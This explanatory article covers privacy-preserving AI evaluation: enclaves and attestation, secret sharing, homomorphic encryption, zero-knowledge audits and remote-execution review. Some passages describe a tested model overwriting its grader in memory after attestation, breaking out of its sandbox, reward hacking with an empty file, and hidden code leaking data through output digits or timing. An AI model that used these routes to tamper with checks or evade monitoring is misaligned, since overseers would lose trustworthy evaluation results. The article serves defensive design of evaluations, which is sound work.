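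This is a good reason not to worry about the operator, but it doesn't help against a flaw or backdoor that every chip shares, and the GPU adds more closed firmware. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents identify different internal GPU processors as the one that performs attestation. They say the discrepancy makes no difference to security because users must trust both processors anyway, but outsiders can't check much about the component that performs attestation if they don't know which one it is.

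### Two parties in one enclave

The enclave described so far protects one customer from the operator. In an evaluation, it must also protect the model owner and the evaluator from each other, because both put secrets into it and neither trusts the other.

The millionaires' puzzle is a simple example. Suppose Ana has $5 million and Ben has $8 million. They agree on a short program that accepts a balance from each of them, outputs the richer person's name, deletes everything and stops. Ana rents an enclave and starts the program. Each sends a nonce, checks the report, and confirms that its hash matches the agreed program. They then encrypt their balances with the enclave's temporary key and send them. Both receive "Ben". Ana's only extra power as the renter is to switch the machine off.

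Now suppose the program lets Ana submit as many balances as she likes. She tries $500 million and learns that Ben has less, then tries $250 million, and keeps halving the range. If Ben has a whole number of dollars below a billion, 30 comparisons are enough to find his exact balance, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. This works even though the encryption hasn't failed and the attestation is genuine. Ben can protect himself only by reading the program before he approves it, both to see what Ana could learn from repeated comparisons and to check where the results go. A program that emails both balances to Ana could have an equally valid attestation.

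In a benchmark run, the owner contributes weights and inference code, and the evaluator contributes, say, 1,000 questions and the code that grades the answers. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which an enclave runs PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The parties verify the enclave, exchange mock assets if their programs need to fit together, and upload the real material. PySyft runs the code only after both parties have approved it. It then sends the result, such as "812 correct", to whichever parties they agreed should receive it.

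Approving the code is much harder than it was for the millionaires, who could read the whole program. The owner's inference code contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide her grading method. Trask and colleagues propose that each side redact the sensitive parts. A tool then checks that the redacted code calls only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data over a network.

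Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead use an enclave that contains a general program for loading and running models. The program contains no secrets, so everyone can read it. The owner supplies the architecture in encrypted form along with the weights. This should work well for a model built from standard operations, but if the architecture needs custom code, the enclave again runs code that the evaluator can't read.

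Even with network access blocked, hidden inference code could leak the evaluator's questions through the approved outputs. The code must read the questions to answer them, so if the owner receives the model's answers, the code could disguise the questions in them. It could even hide a few bits in the last decimal places of a score. A safer agreement would give the full answers only to the evaluator and a rounded score to both parties. The owner might object, because the answers could also reveal something about the model.

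Google didn't use the approved-list method for all the code in the Gemini pilot because that would have meant replacing proprietary functions in the inference code, which the team considered too much engineering work. AVERI, the nonprofit evaluator in one of the tests, knew that outsiders couldn't inspect some of the code and accepted the arrangement. The attestation alone doesn't show what that code did with the questions.

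### When the model owner also runs the cloud

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave, so a user who considers this unlikely can be confident in it. But an attacker with stolen keys wouldn't need them to collude. As Gloria Z notes, anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify a new key, can sign a convincing report about software that never ran.

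The assumption is easiest to accept when the model owner, the cloud operator and the chip maker are three separate companies. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both owner and operator, so the evaluators' main adversary controlled the machines. Intel made the processor and NVIDIA made the GPU. Without their help, Google would have needed a security flaw or a physical attack to forge a hardware signature or read the protected memory. But the machines were in Google's data centre, so it could have attempted a physical attack on its own.

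Verification, which Google also handled, was the weaker point. A dishonest operator in that position could approve a report that should fail, without Intel's help.

Evaluators can now avoid this. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), from Google Cloud, announced that customers of Confidential Space can have Intel's own service verify the report. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed a system that used Intel's service and stored its data with Amazon, and concluded that this arrangement removed the need for implicit trust in Google. That conclusion would be too strong for the pilot's setup, because Intel can confirm that the hash is genuine, but evaluators still can't rebuild the operating system to find out what the hash stands for. They need both independent verification and reproducible builds. NCC Group's earlier review of Confidential Space also excluded attacks in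 which the program's author takes part. An evaluator would worry about such attacks because the model owner writes some of the program used in an evaluation.

The assumption fails completely if the owner also makes the chips, because an evaluator then has no second company to rely on. Google usually runs Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), also of NCC Group, reviewed a Google service built on TPUs. They wrote that user data could reach outsiders only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered this risk unavoidable, since whoever designs a chip can build in a way to extract data. The pilot avoided the problem by running Gemini on an NVIDIA GPU, but moving a much larger model to a different kind of chip could be expensive.

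The risk that a chip maker will collude with a customer depends on the secret being protected. A chip maker that helped a customer read some test questions would risk its whole confidential computing business for very little gain, so collusion over an ordinary benchmark seems unlikely. For treaties between countries, where governments could pressure chip makers, Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable. The risk for test questions about weapons is somewhere between these two cases.

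### Measurement at launch and behaviour afterwards

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make it safer to test very capable models on tasks such as hacking. They write that if a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox (the restricted area where it can run code), the hash would no longer match and the instance would halt immediately, but ordinary attestation doesn't do this.

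The enclave measures software when it loads. Suppose the harness has hash A at startup, and an hour later the model exploits a bug to overwrite the grading function in memory. The register still contains A, because nothing has measured the harness again. If the evaluator requests another report with a new nonce, the chip signs A again. The nonce proves that the report is new, but the measurement in it is an hour old. Even if the harness were measured again and the hash differed, the evaluation would continue unless another program compared the hashes and could shut the machine down.

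In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues warn that if someone leaves remote login enabled, an administrator could change the code after an outsider has received the signed hash. A model that breaks out of its sandbox would be in much the same position as that administrator. Gloria Z similarly notes that an attacker who controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, after startup can replace programs or alter settings without affecting the launch measurement.

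Designers can make such tampering harder. Some processors have registers that software can update during a run, so a monitoring program could repeatedly hash the harness and add each hash to a register. The model must not be able to access the monitor, which would still miss any change that the model reversed between checks. Putting the harness and grader in a separate virtual machine that the model can't modify would probably be simpler. Attestation could then confirm that the separation was in place at the start.

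A model can reward hack without changing any code. If a grader accepts an empty file as a correct answer, the model can submit one and every hash will still match.

Weights cause a different problem because they are loaded after launch. A general loading program has the same hash whichever model it runs, so the basic report doesn't show that the owner supplied the promised model. The program could hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the report. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed hash could cover too little, for instance if the program computes it before quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. A well-designed hash would let the evaluator confirm that two runs used the same model. The evaluator still wouldn't know whether the public gets that model unless the public service provides a comparable attestation.

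### Services that protect users from a provider

Several companies have built or designed enclave systems for ordinary users. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. It originally ran only on Apple chips, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud, announced in June 2026, that uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all of that software so outsiders can inspect it. Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines, according to Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

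Google's *Private AI Compute* similarly promises that a user's data in its service is accessible to no one else, "not even Google". Anderson and colleagues, who reviewed the service, reached a narrower conclusion. They found strong protection against a rogue administrator, but a central Google system decides which servers to trust. The Hacker News quotes Google as saying it compares attestations with "internal reference values". Google publishes hashes of the software and says it will later let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

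Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a design for such a service. It covers protection of the user's data and the owner's weights separately, and a system can provide either or both. A version that protects both comes closest to what an evaluation needs, but the paper covers only running a model, not fine-tuning or interpretability research. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch private clouds by mid-2027.

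| System | Secrets it protects | From whom | Main chips | Who checks the attestation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | Users' requests | Apple and Google | Intel, NVIDIA | The user's device, under Apple's rules |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users' requests | Google's staff and outsiders | AMD, Google | Google's central system |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Users' data, weights, or both | The other parties | Not fixed | The data's owner or a key service |
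| 2026 Gemini pilot | Test questions and weights | Evaluator and owner, from each other | Intel, NVIDIA | Google's service |

Users of these commercial services send a prompt and get an answer. They don't bring their own code, so the provider needn't worry that a user's program will copy the weights, and they don't need proof of exactly which model answered. An evaluator may need to run her own grading code, collect logits and show readers which version she tested, and the consumer services weren't built to support any of these tasks.

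The consumer services also protect users partly through anonymity. Google's service sends traffic through relays that conceal the user's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily pick out one person's requests. This doesn't help an evaluator much, because the model's owner knows who she is and when her test will run, and may have set up the enclave specially for her.

Google's service also runs its safety filters in enclaves, so they can screen the model's responses without exposing them to Google's staff. A model owner could use the same method to watch for misuse during a private test. But if the benchmark contains dangerous questions, the filters might block the answers the evaluator needs. The parties would have to agree beforehand on which filters to turn off, and include that setting in the measurement.

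## Encrypted computation and zero-knowledge proofs

An evaluator who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. Cryptographic methods can replace that trust with assumptions about mathematics or about which parties will collude. These methods need far more computation than an enclave, so enclaves are the practical alternative.

Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell proposed testing secret models this way in 2018, before ChatGPT, in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*. Their opening example is Volkswagen, which designed diesel engines to behave differently during emissions tests. They prove that for any finite test there can be a model that gets every test item right and everything else wrong, so the model's maker shouldn't see the test. The tester shouldn't see the model either, because a buyer running the test could choose questions the model fails in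 order to lower the price. They proposed calculating the score by secure multi-party computation, so that neither side sees the other's material.

### Adding and multiplying split secrets

The simplest form of secure multi-party computation uses additive secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking parts. Suppose the model's owner has a weight of 7, the evaluator has an input of 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 107 becomes 7.

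The owner splits its 7 by picking a random number, 62, and subtracting it from 107 to get 45. It keeps 62 and sends 45 to the evaluator. She splits her 5 into 81 and 24, sends 81 to the owner and keeps 24. To add the two secrets, each side adds the shares it holds. The owner gets 62 + 81 = 143, which counts as 43, and the evaluator gets 45 + 24 = 69. They add these results and get 112, which counts as 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

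The owner chose 62 at random, so 45 fits every weight from 0 to 99 equally well. The evaluator therefore learns nothing from the 45, however much computing power she has. *Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* (2025) calls this perfect security.

Multiplication is harder. The product, (62 + 45) × (81 + 24), expands into four terms. The owner can calculate 62 × 81 alone and the evaluator 45 × 24, but 62 × 24 and 45 × 81 each need one share from each party. If they exchanged those shares, they would reveal their secrets.

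The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*. Somebody prepares the triple in advance and gives each side a share of each number, so neither side knows *a*, *b* or *c*.

| Number | Owner's share | Evaluator's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight *w* = 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Input *x* = 5 | 81 | 24 |
| *a* = 34 | 50 | 84 |
| *b* = 19 | 73 | 46 |
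| *c* = 46 | 12 | 34 |

Each side subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *w*, and they publish the results, 12 and 61. These add up to *d* = *w* − *a* = 73. They do the same with *x* and *b*, publishing 8 and 78, to get *e* = *x* − *b* = 86. Publishing *d* and *e* is safe because *a* and *b* are random and act as masks. Since *w* = *a* + *d* and *x* = *b* + *e*,

*wx* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*.

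Both sides know *d* and *e*, so each can calculate its part of this formula from its own shares. The owner, who also adds *de*, gets 12 + 73 × 73 + 86 × 50 + 73 × 86 = 15,919, which counts as 19. The evaluator gets 34 + 73 × 46 + 86 × 84 = 10,616, which counts as 16. Their results add up to 35, which is 7 × 5.

A triple is safe to use only once (*PRECAD*, 2021). If the owner used the same *a* to mask a second weight of 9, the two published differences would be 73 and 75, and the evaluator would learn that the second weight is larger by 2.

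A neural network needs an enormous number of these multiplications. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes software from Facebook that runs whole networks on secret shares. The software turns fractional weights into whole numbers by multiplying them by a large constant and rounding. A trusted third party supplies the triples without ever seeing the weights or the questions. But if it told the evaluator that *a* was 34, she could add the published 73 and recover the weight, so the owner has to assume that the third party and the evaluator don't collude. Knott and colleagues planned to add ways to make triples without a third party.

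### Parties that follow the protocol and parties that cheat

Cryptographers call a party honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, if it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false numbers. Knott and colleagues prove that their system protects an honest party's data even if all the other parties pool what they have seen, provided every party follows the protocol.

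Cheating is easy in the basic version. If the final score is 812 and the owner adds 1 to its last share, both sides will calculate 813 and the evaluator won't notice. Protocols that are secure against malicious parties attach a secret check value to every shared number. To avoid detection, a party that changes a share must also guess the matching change to the check value. These protocols need more computation and more messages.

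Even such a protocol doesn't stop the owner from entering a different model at the start. The calculation would be correct, but the score would be for a model that customers never use.

The parties may also hire two outside companies to hold the shares and do the computing. Privacy then depends on the companies not colluding, because together they could add up the shares and read everything.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for private benchmarking. In its multi-party option, the owner's machine and the evaluator's machine run the model together, so neither side hands its material to a host. This option assumes that both sides follow the protocol and know the model's architecture. It may be reasonable to expect a well-known company to follow the protocol, since it has a reputation to lose. The need to share the architecture is a bigger obstacle for frontier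 models, because their owners treat it as a trade secret.

### Homomorphic encryption and its noise

Using homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts her questions with a key that only she has. The owner runs its model on the encrypted questions and returns encrypted answers, which she decrypts. The weights never leave the owner's machines, and the owner cannot read her questions.

A toy scheme shows how this can work, though its numbers are far too small to be secure. The secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the evaluator adds it to a random multiple of 1,001 and a small random even number, called noise. To decrypt, she divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0.

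Suppose she encrypts four 1s, and the remainders are 7, 11, 11 and 7. The first ciphertext might be 52,059, which is 52 × 1,001 + 7. If the owner multiplies the first two ciphertexts, the remainder is 7 × 11 = 77, which is odd, so the product decrypts correctly to 1. Multiplying by the third gives 847, which is still odd. Multiplying by the fourth gives 5,929, which is larger than the key, so the evaluator sees the remainder 924. Because 924 is even, the product decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

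The evaluator can't leave out the noise, because every encryption of 0 would then be an exact multiple of 1,001, and anyone who collected a few could find the key as their common divisor. Most practical schemes rely on a related problem called learning with errors, in which the attacker sees many equations involving the same secret numbers, each slightly wrong. Ordinary algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve them with the errors. Learning with errors is a lattice problem because it amounts to finding a grid point close to a given point, in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions or more.

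Additions increase the noise slowly and multiplications much faster, so a scheme allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. A procedure called bootstrapping reduces the noise by running the decryption steps on data that remains encrypted. It is slow, so designers try to use it as little as possible.

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, are awkward to run under homomorphic encryption. Much of a transformer is matrix multiplication, which the encryption can handle, but each layer also has non-linear steps that can't be computed exactly with only additions and multiplications. Softmax, which sets how much attention each token gives to the others, needs exponentials and a division. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range, needs division by a square root.

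Designers replace these functions with approximations. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 is close to e*ˣ* when *x* is small. At *x* = 1 it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72. At *x* = −5 it gives −12.3 instead of 0.007, so softmax could produce a negative share of attention. A better approximation is (1 + *x*/256)²⁵⁶, which gives 0.0064 at *x* = −5. But it takes eight successive squarings for one part of one layer, and each squaring increases the noise. Knott and colleagues also use a limit approximation like this one for exponentials on secret shares, where the extra multiplications require more messages between the parties instead of adding noise.

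Basic homomorphic encryption doesn't verify what the owner computes. The owner could run a stronger model than the one it sells, and the evaluator couldn't tell. As with an enclave, a malicious owner could also hide the questions in the answers, so the evaluator would have to keep the answers private.

### Commitments and the audit protocol

Sometimes the test is public and only the model is secret, in which case the owner could make up the score. The solution starts with a commitment, which Rajore and colleagues compare to a locked box that one party hands to another, so that the recipient can't see inside and the sender can't change the contents. The owner can make this commitment by publishing a hash of its weights combined with a random number. The random number stops outsiders from hashing models they already have and looking for a match.

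Commitments are useful for benchmarks too. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an evaluator commit to each of her secret questions. An auditor then picks 100 at random, and she opens those commitments for the auditor to check. If fewer than 95% of the questions were good, the chance that all 100 pass would be less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The commitments prevent her from replacing bad questions after she learns which ones the auditor picked. She could still use different questions in the real test, so she would also have to prove that she used the committed set.

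A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The prover first writes the computation as a long list of equations. For example, to show that *c* is the larger of *a* and *b*, it proves that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0 and that neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. The proof system then combines the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so checking them at a random point will almost certainly expose a false claim.

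The owner runs the model on unencrypted numbers and has to prove only that the results are right. This makes exponentials less of a problem than in homomorphic encryption, because the owner can look them up in a public table and prove that it did so correctly.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) turned this into an audit protocol in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The owner converts its model into equations and commits to the weights by publishing their hash. It then runs the public test normally and produces a proof for each answer, showing that weights with that hash gave that answer to that question. If the owner releases all the proofs, readers can recalculate the score, but they also see the answers, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. The owner can instead produce one more proof, which shows that the individual proofs are valid and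 reveals only the score. Anyone can check the result without contacting the owner again.

The verifier relies on the proof system being sound, which means that nobody can feasibly produce a convincing proof of a false statement. The system that South and colleagues used also needs a one-time setup, which leaves behind secret data that could undermine its security. Many people contribute to the setup in turn, and it is secure if at least one of them destroys their share of the secret data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) report in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that more than 75 people had contributed to the setup available to them. They also mention an alternative that needs no setup but has larger proofs.

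If a test is public, a model's owner can train on it before committing to the model's weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) address this by having the auditor choose the scoring method before the owner commits and the questions afterwards. Their design assumes that the owner may cheat but that the auditor follows the procedure. It covers models with up to 13 billion weights, but they benchmarked the operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the times. This is weaker evidence than a complete audit of a real model.

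The owner sees the questions once the auditor has chosen them, since it needs them to produce the proof. It could train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new questions each time. This kind of proof wouldn't have helped the ARC Prize Foundation in June 2026, because the foundation wanted to keep its puzzles secret from Anthropic.

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes proofs that hide the inputs, the weights or both from the person checking the proof. Whoever produces the proof must know both the inputs and the weights. When a model's weights are public, an evaluator could therefore use such a proof to show that her score is genuine without publishing her questions.

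### From the committed model to the one customers use

A proven score shows that the owner has a model that does well, but not that customers get the same model. South and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model for safety, reports its results, and then sells the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better.

Their remedy is to let customers challenge an answer they have received by asking the owner to prove that weights with the published hash produce it from their prompt. The owner can answer immediately and produce the proof later, so ordinary use doesn't slow down. If a company used a cheaper model for 10% of requests and couldn't produce proofs for those answers, 50 random challenges would have a 99.5% chance of catching it.

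South and colleagues acknowledge that this proves only that the committed model can give the answer, not that it gave it at the time. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so almost any good model could produce almost any sensible reply. The proof is therefore weak evidence that the committed model gave the reply, unless the owner also commits to the random numbers beforehand. The proof also uses a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may occasionally answer differently from the original.

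The published hash covers the weights, but a commercial chatbot also has hidden instructions, filters and search tools that affect its answers. A customer who wants to check the whole product needs commitments to those as well.

### Claims about training data

A photographer may want to know whether a company trained its model on her pictures. The company could commit to a dataset and prove that her pictures aren't in it, but it might have trained the model on a different dataset. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed a protocol called ZkAudit that lets the company also prove it trained the model on the committed dataset.

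The company commits to every item in its dataset. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which the items are used in training, because a company that chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour. The company then proves that it carried out every training step correctly, and it commits to the final weights. After that, an outsider can propose any calculation on the data and weights. The company can refuse if it objects; otherwise, it publishes the result with a proof.

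In their copyright audit, the company proves that the main features of every training image differ from those of the copyright holder's image. They tried this on 1,020 training images of flowers. Language models are far larger, and Liang and colleagues consider proving every step of a language model's training impractical with current methods.

The audit would have two limits even if the proofs took little computation. First, the protocol can start from a public model that somebody else trained, in which case the proof covers only the later training. If the photographer's pictures were in the public model's training data, the audit wouldn't find them. Second, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their protocol doesn't protect against tampering with the data itself, and that a complete audit would have to check where the data came from and how the company prepared it.

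Liang and colleagues propose an easier test that needs no proof of training. The owner proves how well its committed model predicts a particular text, and an unusually good prediction suggests that the model has memorised it. This is weaker evidence, because a model can also learn to predict a famous speech from other documents that quote it.

### Which method suits which study

| Research task | Method | What it hides | What it verifies | Main assumption |
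| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private questions on a private model | Multi-party computation | Questions from the owner, weights from the evaluator | The calculation, but only in versions that resist cheating | Parties or servers don't collude; in basic versions, they also follow the protocol |
| Private questions on a private model | Homomorphic encryption | Questions from the owner, weights from the evaluator | Nothing in the basic version | A lattice problem is hard |
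| Public test on a secret model | Zero-knowledge proof | Weights from everyone but the owner | That the committed model earned the score | The proof system is sound |
| Claim about training data | Proof of training and of the audit | Data and weights from everyone but the owner | That the committed data produced the model, and the audit's result | The proof system is sound |

An evaluator who wants stronger guarantees could combine the methods, using multi-party computation to keep her questions secret and requiring a proof that the weights the owner enters match a published commitment. Each added protection requires more computation.

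None of these methods works well for agent evaluations. South and colleagues point out that even for a simple programming test, a proof that kept the code written by the model secret would have to cover running that code as well as writing it. It is also hard to write equations for the judgement of a human reviewer who spots reward hacking in a transcript.

For this kind of work, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving both sides' secrets to a language model that keeps no memory and can return only permitted answers. They accept that its guarantees would be weaker than those of cryptography, which have formal definitions and proofs.

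### What a security proof leaves out

A typical security proof for multi-party computation shows that a party could have made up everything it saw. In the multiplication example, the evaluator saw numbers such as 45, 12 and 73. Someone who knew only her input and the agreed output could generate a list of random numbers that looked just the same, so she can't have learned anything more about the weight from the messages. The proof applies to the protocol as written, under the stated assumptions.

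Programmers can still make mistakes when implementing the protocol. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues show how to prove a division. For 17 divided by 5, the owner proves that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, is at least 0 and less than 5. If a programmer forgets the condition on the remainder, the owner can claim that the answer is 1, because 17 = 1 × 5 + 12 is also true. The verifier would accept this false result even though the proof system worked correctly. Predictable random numbers would be just as damaging for secret sharing, since anyone who could guess the 62 would know the weight.

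Allen and colleagues warn that the blockchain industry often uses "zero-knowledge" for any proof that is short and quick to check, even if it hides nothing. A model owner who bought a product with this label might accidentally publish information about the model's weights.

The security proof also does not cover what the agreed result reveals, as in the millionaires' puzzle. An owner who submits many slightly different models can gradually learn about the questions from changes in the score. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest announcing only whether each model passed and adding randomness to the decision. They prove that the number of models an evaluator can safely test then grows almost as fast as the square of the number of questions. However, models close to the pass mark may get the wrong verdict.

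## Remote execution with checks on code and outputs

Enclaves and encryption can keep a model secret while a program runs on it, but someone still has to decide which programs an outside researcher may run and which results she may receive. In remote execution, the model or dataset stays where it is, the researcher sends code to it, and someone makes those decisions by checking the code before it runs and the results before they are released. This can be done on an ordinary server if the researcher doesn't mind the operator seeing her code and data, or inside an enclave if she does.

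### From mock asset to released result

The owner first publishes a mock asset. For a set of chatbot logs, this could be a table with the real column names and invented conversations. The researcher writes her code against the mock, fixes the bugs, and submits the code with a description of what it should run on. If a reviewer approves it, the host runs it on the real asset. Someone then checks the result before the host releases it.

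PySyft organises this workflow around a server called a Datasite, which stores an organisation's sensitive assets and controls who can use them. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot in which AISI and Anthropic each had a Datasite and the computation ran in an enclave. The researcher could write Python code using any packages she liked.

Her submission also carried three kinds of policy. An input policy limits which assets the code may use. An output policy limits what the code may release, how often and to whom. A run-time policy sets the conditions for running the code, such as use of a particular enclave. PySyft, for example, has a ready-made single-use request that accepts only the named assets and allows one run.

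Both organisations reviewed the code and policies and signed everything that would run. A shared log recorded each action. The whole process took about half an hour, even with everyone on one call. The enclave then ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

This procedure had no separate inspection of the result, and neither does the one in *Double Blind Evals*, so the code review also has to serve as the output check. That is reasonable if the output is a single score, because reviewers can tell from the code what it will contain. They can't predict the contents of 500 pages of model answers that way.

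### Remote interpretability

Experiments on a model's internals usually insert code between the model's steps to read or change activations. This is awkward remotely because the experiment and the model normally run as one program. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate the two.

NNsight is a Python library that runs on the researcher's own computer and records the operations she wants to perform on a model, without carrying them out. The record is an intervention graph, in which each operation is linked to the values it uses and the value it produces. Some links read values from the model, and others write new values into it. She sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that already has the model loaded. NDIF carries out her operations at the right points while the model runs and returns only the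 values she marked for saving.

In one example, a researcher gives Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, so it might write "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code. The only restriction is that a graph can't contain loops. For instance, a researcher can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

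A graph should be easier to review than an ordinary script, because it lists every operation and every value that will leave the server. A program could reject any graph that saves too much data. By contrast, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for similar experiments, runs arbitrary code, so several people can't safely share one copy of a model and each needs their own.

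NNsight has its own kind of mock asset, a "meta" version of the model that has the structure but no weights. The researcher downloads it, and NNsight can use it to check that her operations fit together. This is harmless for an open model, but the owner of a closed one would be publishing its architecture. The owner could instead publish a skeleton that exposes only a few points, such as the output of each layer, though researchers would still learn the number and width of the layers.

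NDIF's creators mainly wanted to reduce the cost of studying large models. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied small, weak models, even though much better open models existed. Running a very large model takes many expensive GPUs, so NDIF loads one copy and lets researchers share it. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free and runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Users need an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can run the software on their own hardware.

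In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, gpt-j-6b and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, and offered to load other open models on demand, including checkpoints. The instructions for new users also mention NDIF hosting DeepSeek-R1 models, which are open too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of closed models a key limitation, though they think companies could technically support the system. Companies don't seem to have done so. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that the APIs of most widely used models offer at most log-probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities).

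NDIF would need changes before an owner could safely load a closed model into it. It gives users a copy of the model's parameters so that their experiments can't damage the shared original or interfere with one another. But a researcher who can read a copy of secret weights can also save it, so the host would have to block that operation.

Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, suggests limiting how much data can leave the server. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes two terabytes. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would use the entire allowance for 200 days, and the host should notice. Bau argues that the limit would hardly affect legitimate users because they can do most of their calculations on the server. However, a thief who wanted only one of 100 equally sized layers would need two days.

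### One request through every check

Suppose a researcher suspects that layer 40 of a closed model registers whether a prompt looks like a test. She has 200 prompts that look like tests and 200 ordinary ones. At the last token of each prompt *x*, the layer produces a list of 8,192 activations, *h*(*x*). She wants the difference between the two averages:

*d* = (1/200) Σ *h*(test prompts) − (1/200) Σ *h*(ordinary prompts).

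If she is right, adding *d* to the activations might make the model behave as if it were being tested. Her request could carry these policies:

| Policy | Rule for this request |
| --- | --- |
| Input | One named version of the model, layer 40 only, and two prompt files with fixed hashes |
| Output | One list of 8,192 numbers, released once, to the researcher only |
| Run-time | An attested enclave with no network connection, for an hour at most |

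She first runs the code on a mock model with random weights. The code returns 200 numbers instead of 8,192 because she averaged across the wrong dimension. She fixes this before anyone reviews the code.

The code reviewer confirms that the program reads only layer 40 and saves only *d*. At two bytes per number, *d* takes up 16 kilobytes. Saving the activations for all 400 prompts separately would take 6.6 megabytes, and the owner may not want to release that much detail. The reviewer also has to check the prompt files for repeats, because if each file contained one prompt repeated 200 times, the averages would be the activations for two individual prompts. If the prompts are secret, the reviewer can't do this check, so the program has to count the distinct prompts and stop if there are too few.

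After the run, a program can confirm that the output is a list of 8,192 numbers in the usual range, and then round the numbers. A human checker can't check much more, because a list with a hidden message and a list with no hidden message would both look like noise. If the code hid one bit in the last digit of each number, the list would carry a kilobyte of text, or roughly 170 words.

The researcher could instead leave *d* on the server, use it to classify 100 new prompts, and receive only the number it classified correctly. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues already calculate measures like this on the server to avoid sending large files. A later request could then add *d* to the model's activations without her seeing it. This would be much easier to check, but she would need another approval each time she wanted to examine *d* in a new way.

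The checker also needs a record of earlier requests, because a second run with one prompt removed would expose that prompt's activations by subtraction.

### Approving code that the reviewer can't read

The reviewer in this example could read the whole program. When one side redacts part of its code, the tool that Trask and colleagues propose checks the hidden part against an allow-list of approved functions. They argue that if the basic operations on the list don't send data anywhere, no function built only from them can either, however many layers it has. Hidden code can therefore be very complicated without being able to contact the outside world.

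The basic operations are also too simple to contain trade secrets, so the list can be public. The tool is called syft-restrict, and the enclave gives the other side an attestation of its result.

The list has to exclude more than network functions. A function that writes a file is unsafe if another program might later send the file out. Python code can also assemble a function's name from pieces of text while it runs, and then call that function. Searching the source for forbidden names would miss such a call, so the checking tool also has to ban the language features that make it possible.

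Code that passes the checks can still leak information through timing. A hidden function could run for ten extra minutes whenever the questions mention anthrax, and the machine's operator could infer this from when the job finished. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, address a similar leak, in which the time a model takes reveals the length of its answer. They make the model produce the same number of tokens every time and discard the padding. Error messages also need checking, because a crash report may include the question that caused the crash.

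The allow-list also doesn't stop leaks through the agreed result, but the size of the result limits how much can leak in one run. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits. The owner has little reason to fear that an evaluator will steal the weights this way, because a trillion weights at 16 bits each contain 16 trillion bits, which would take about 1.6 trillion runs to extract.

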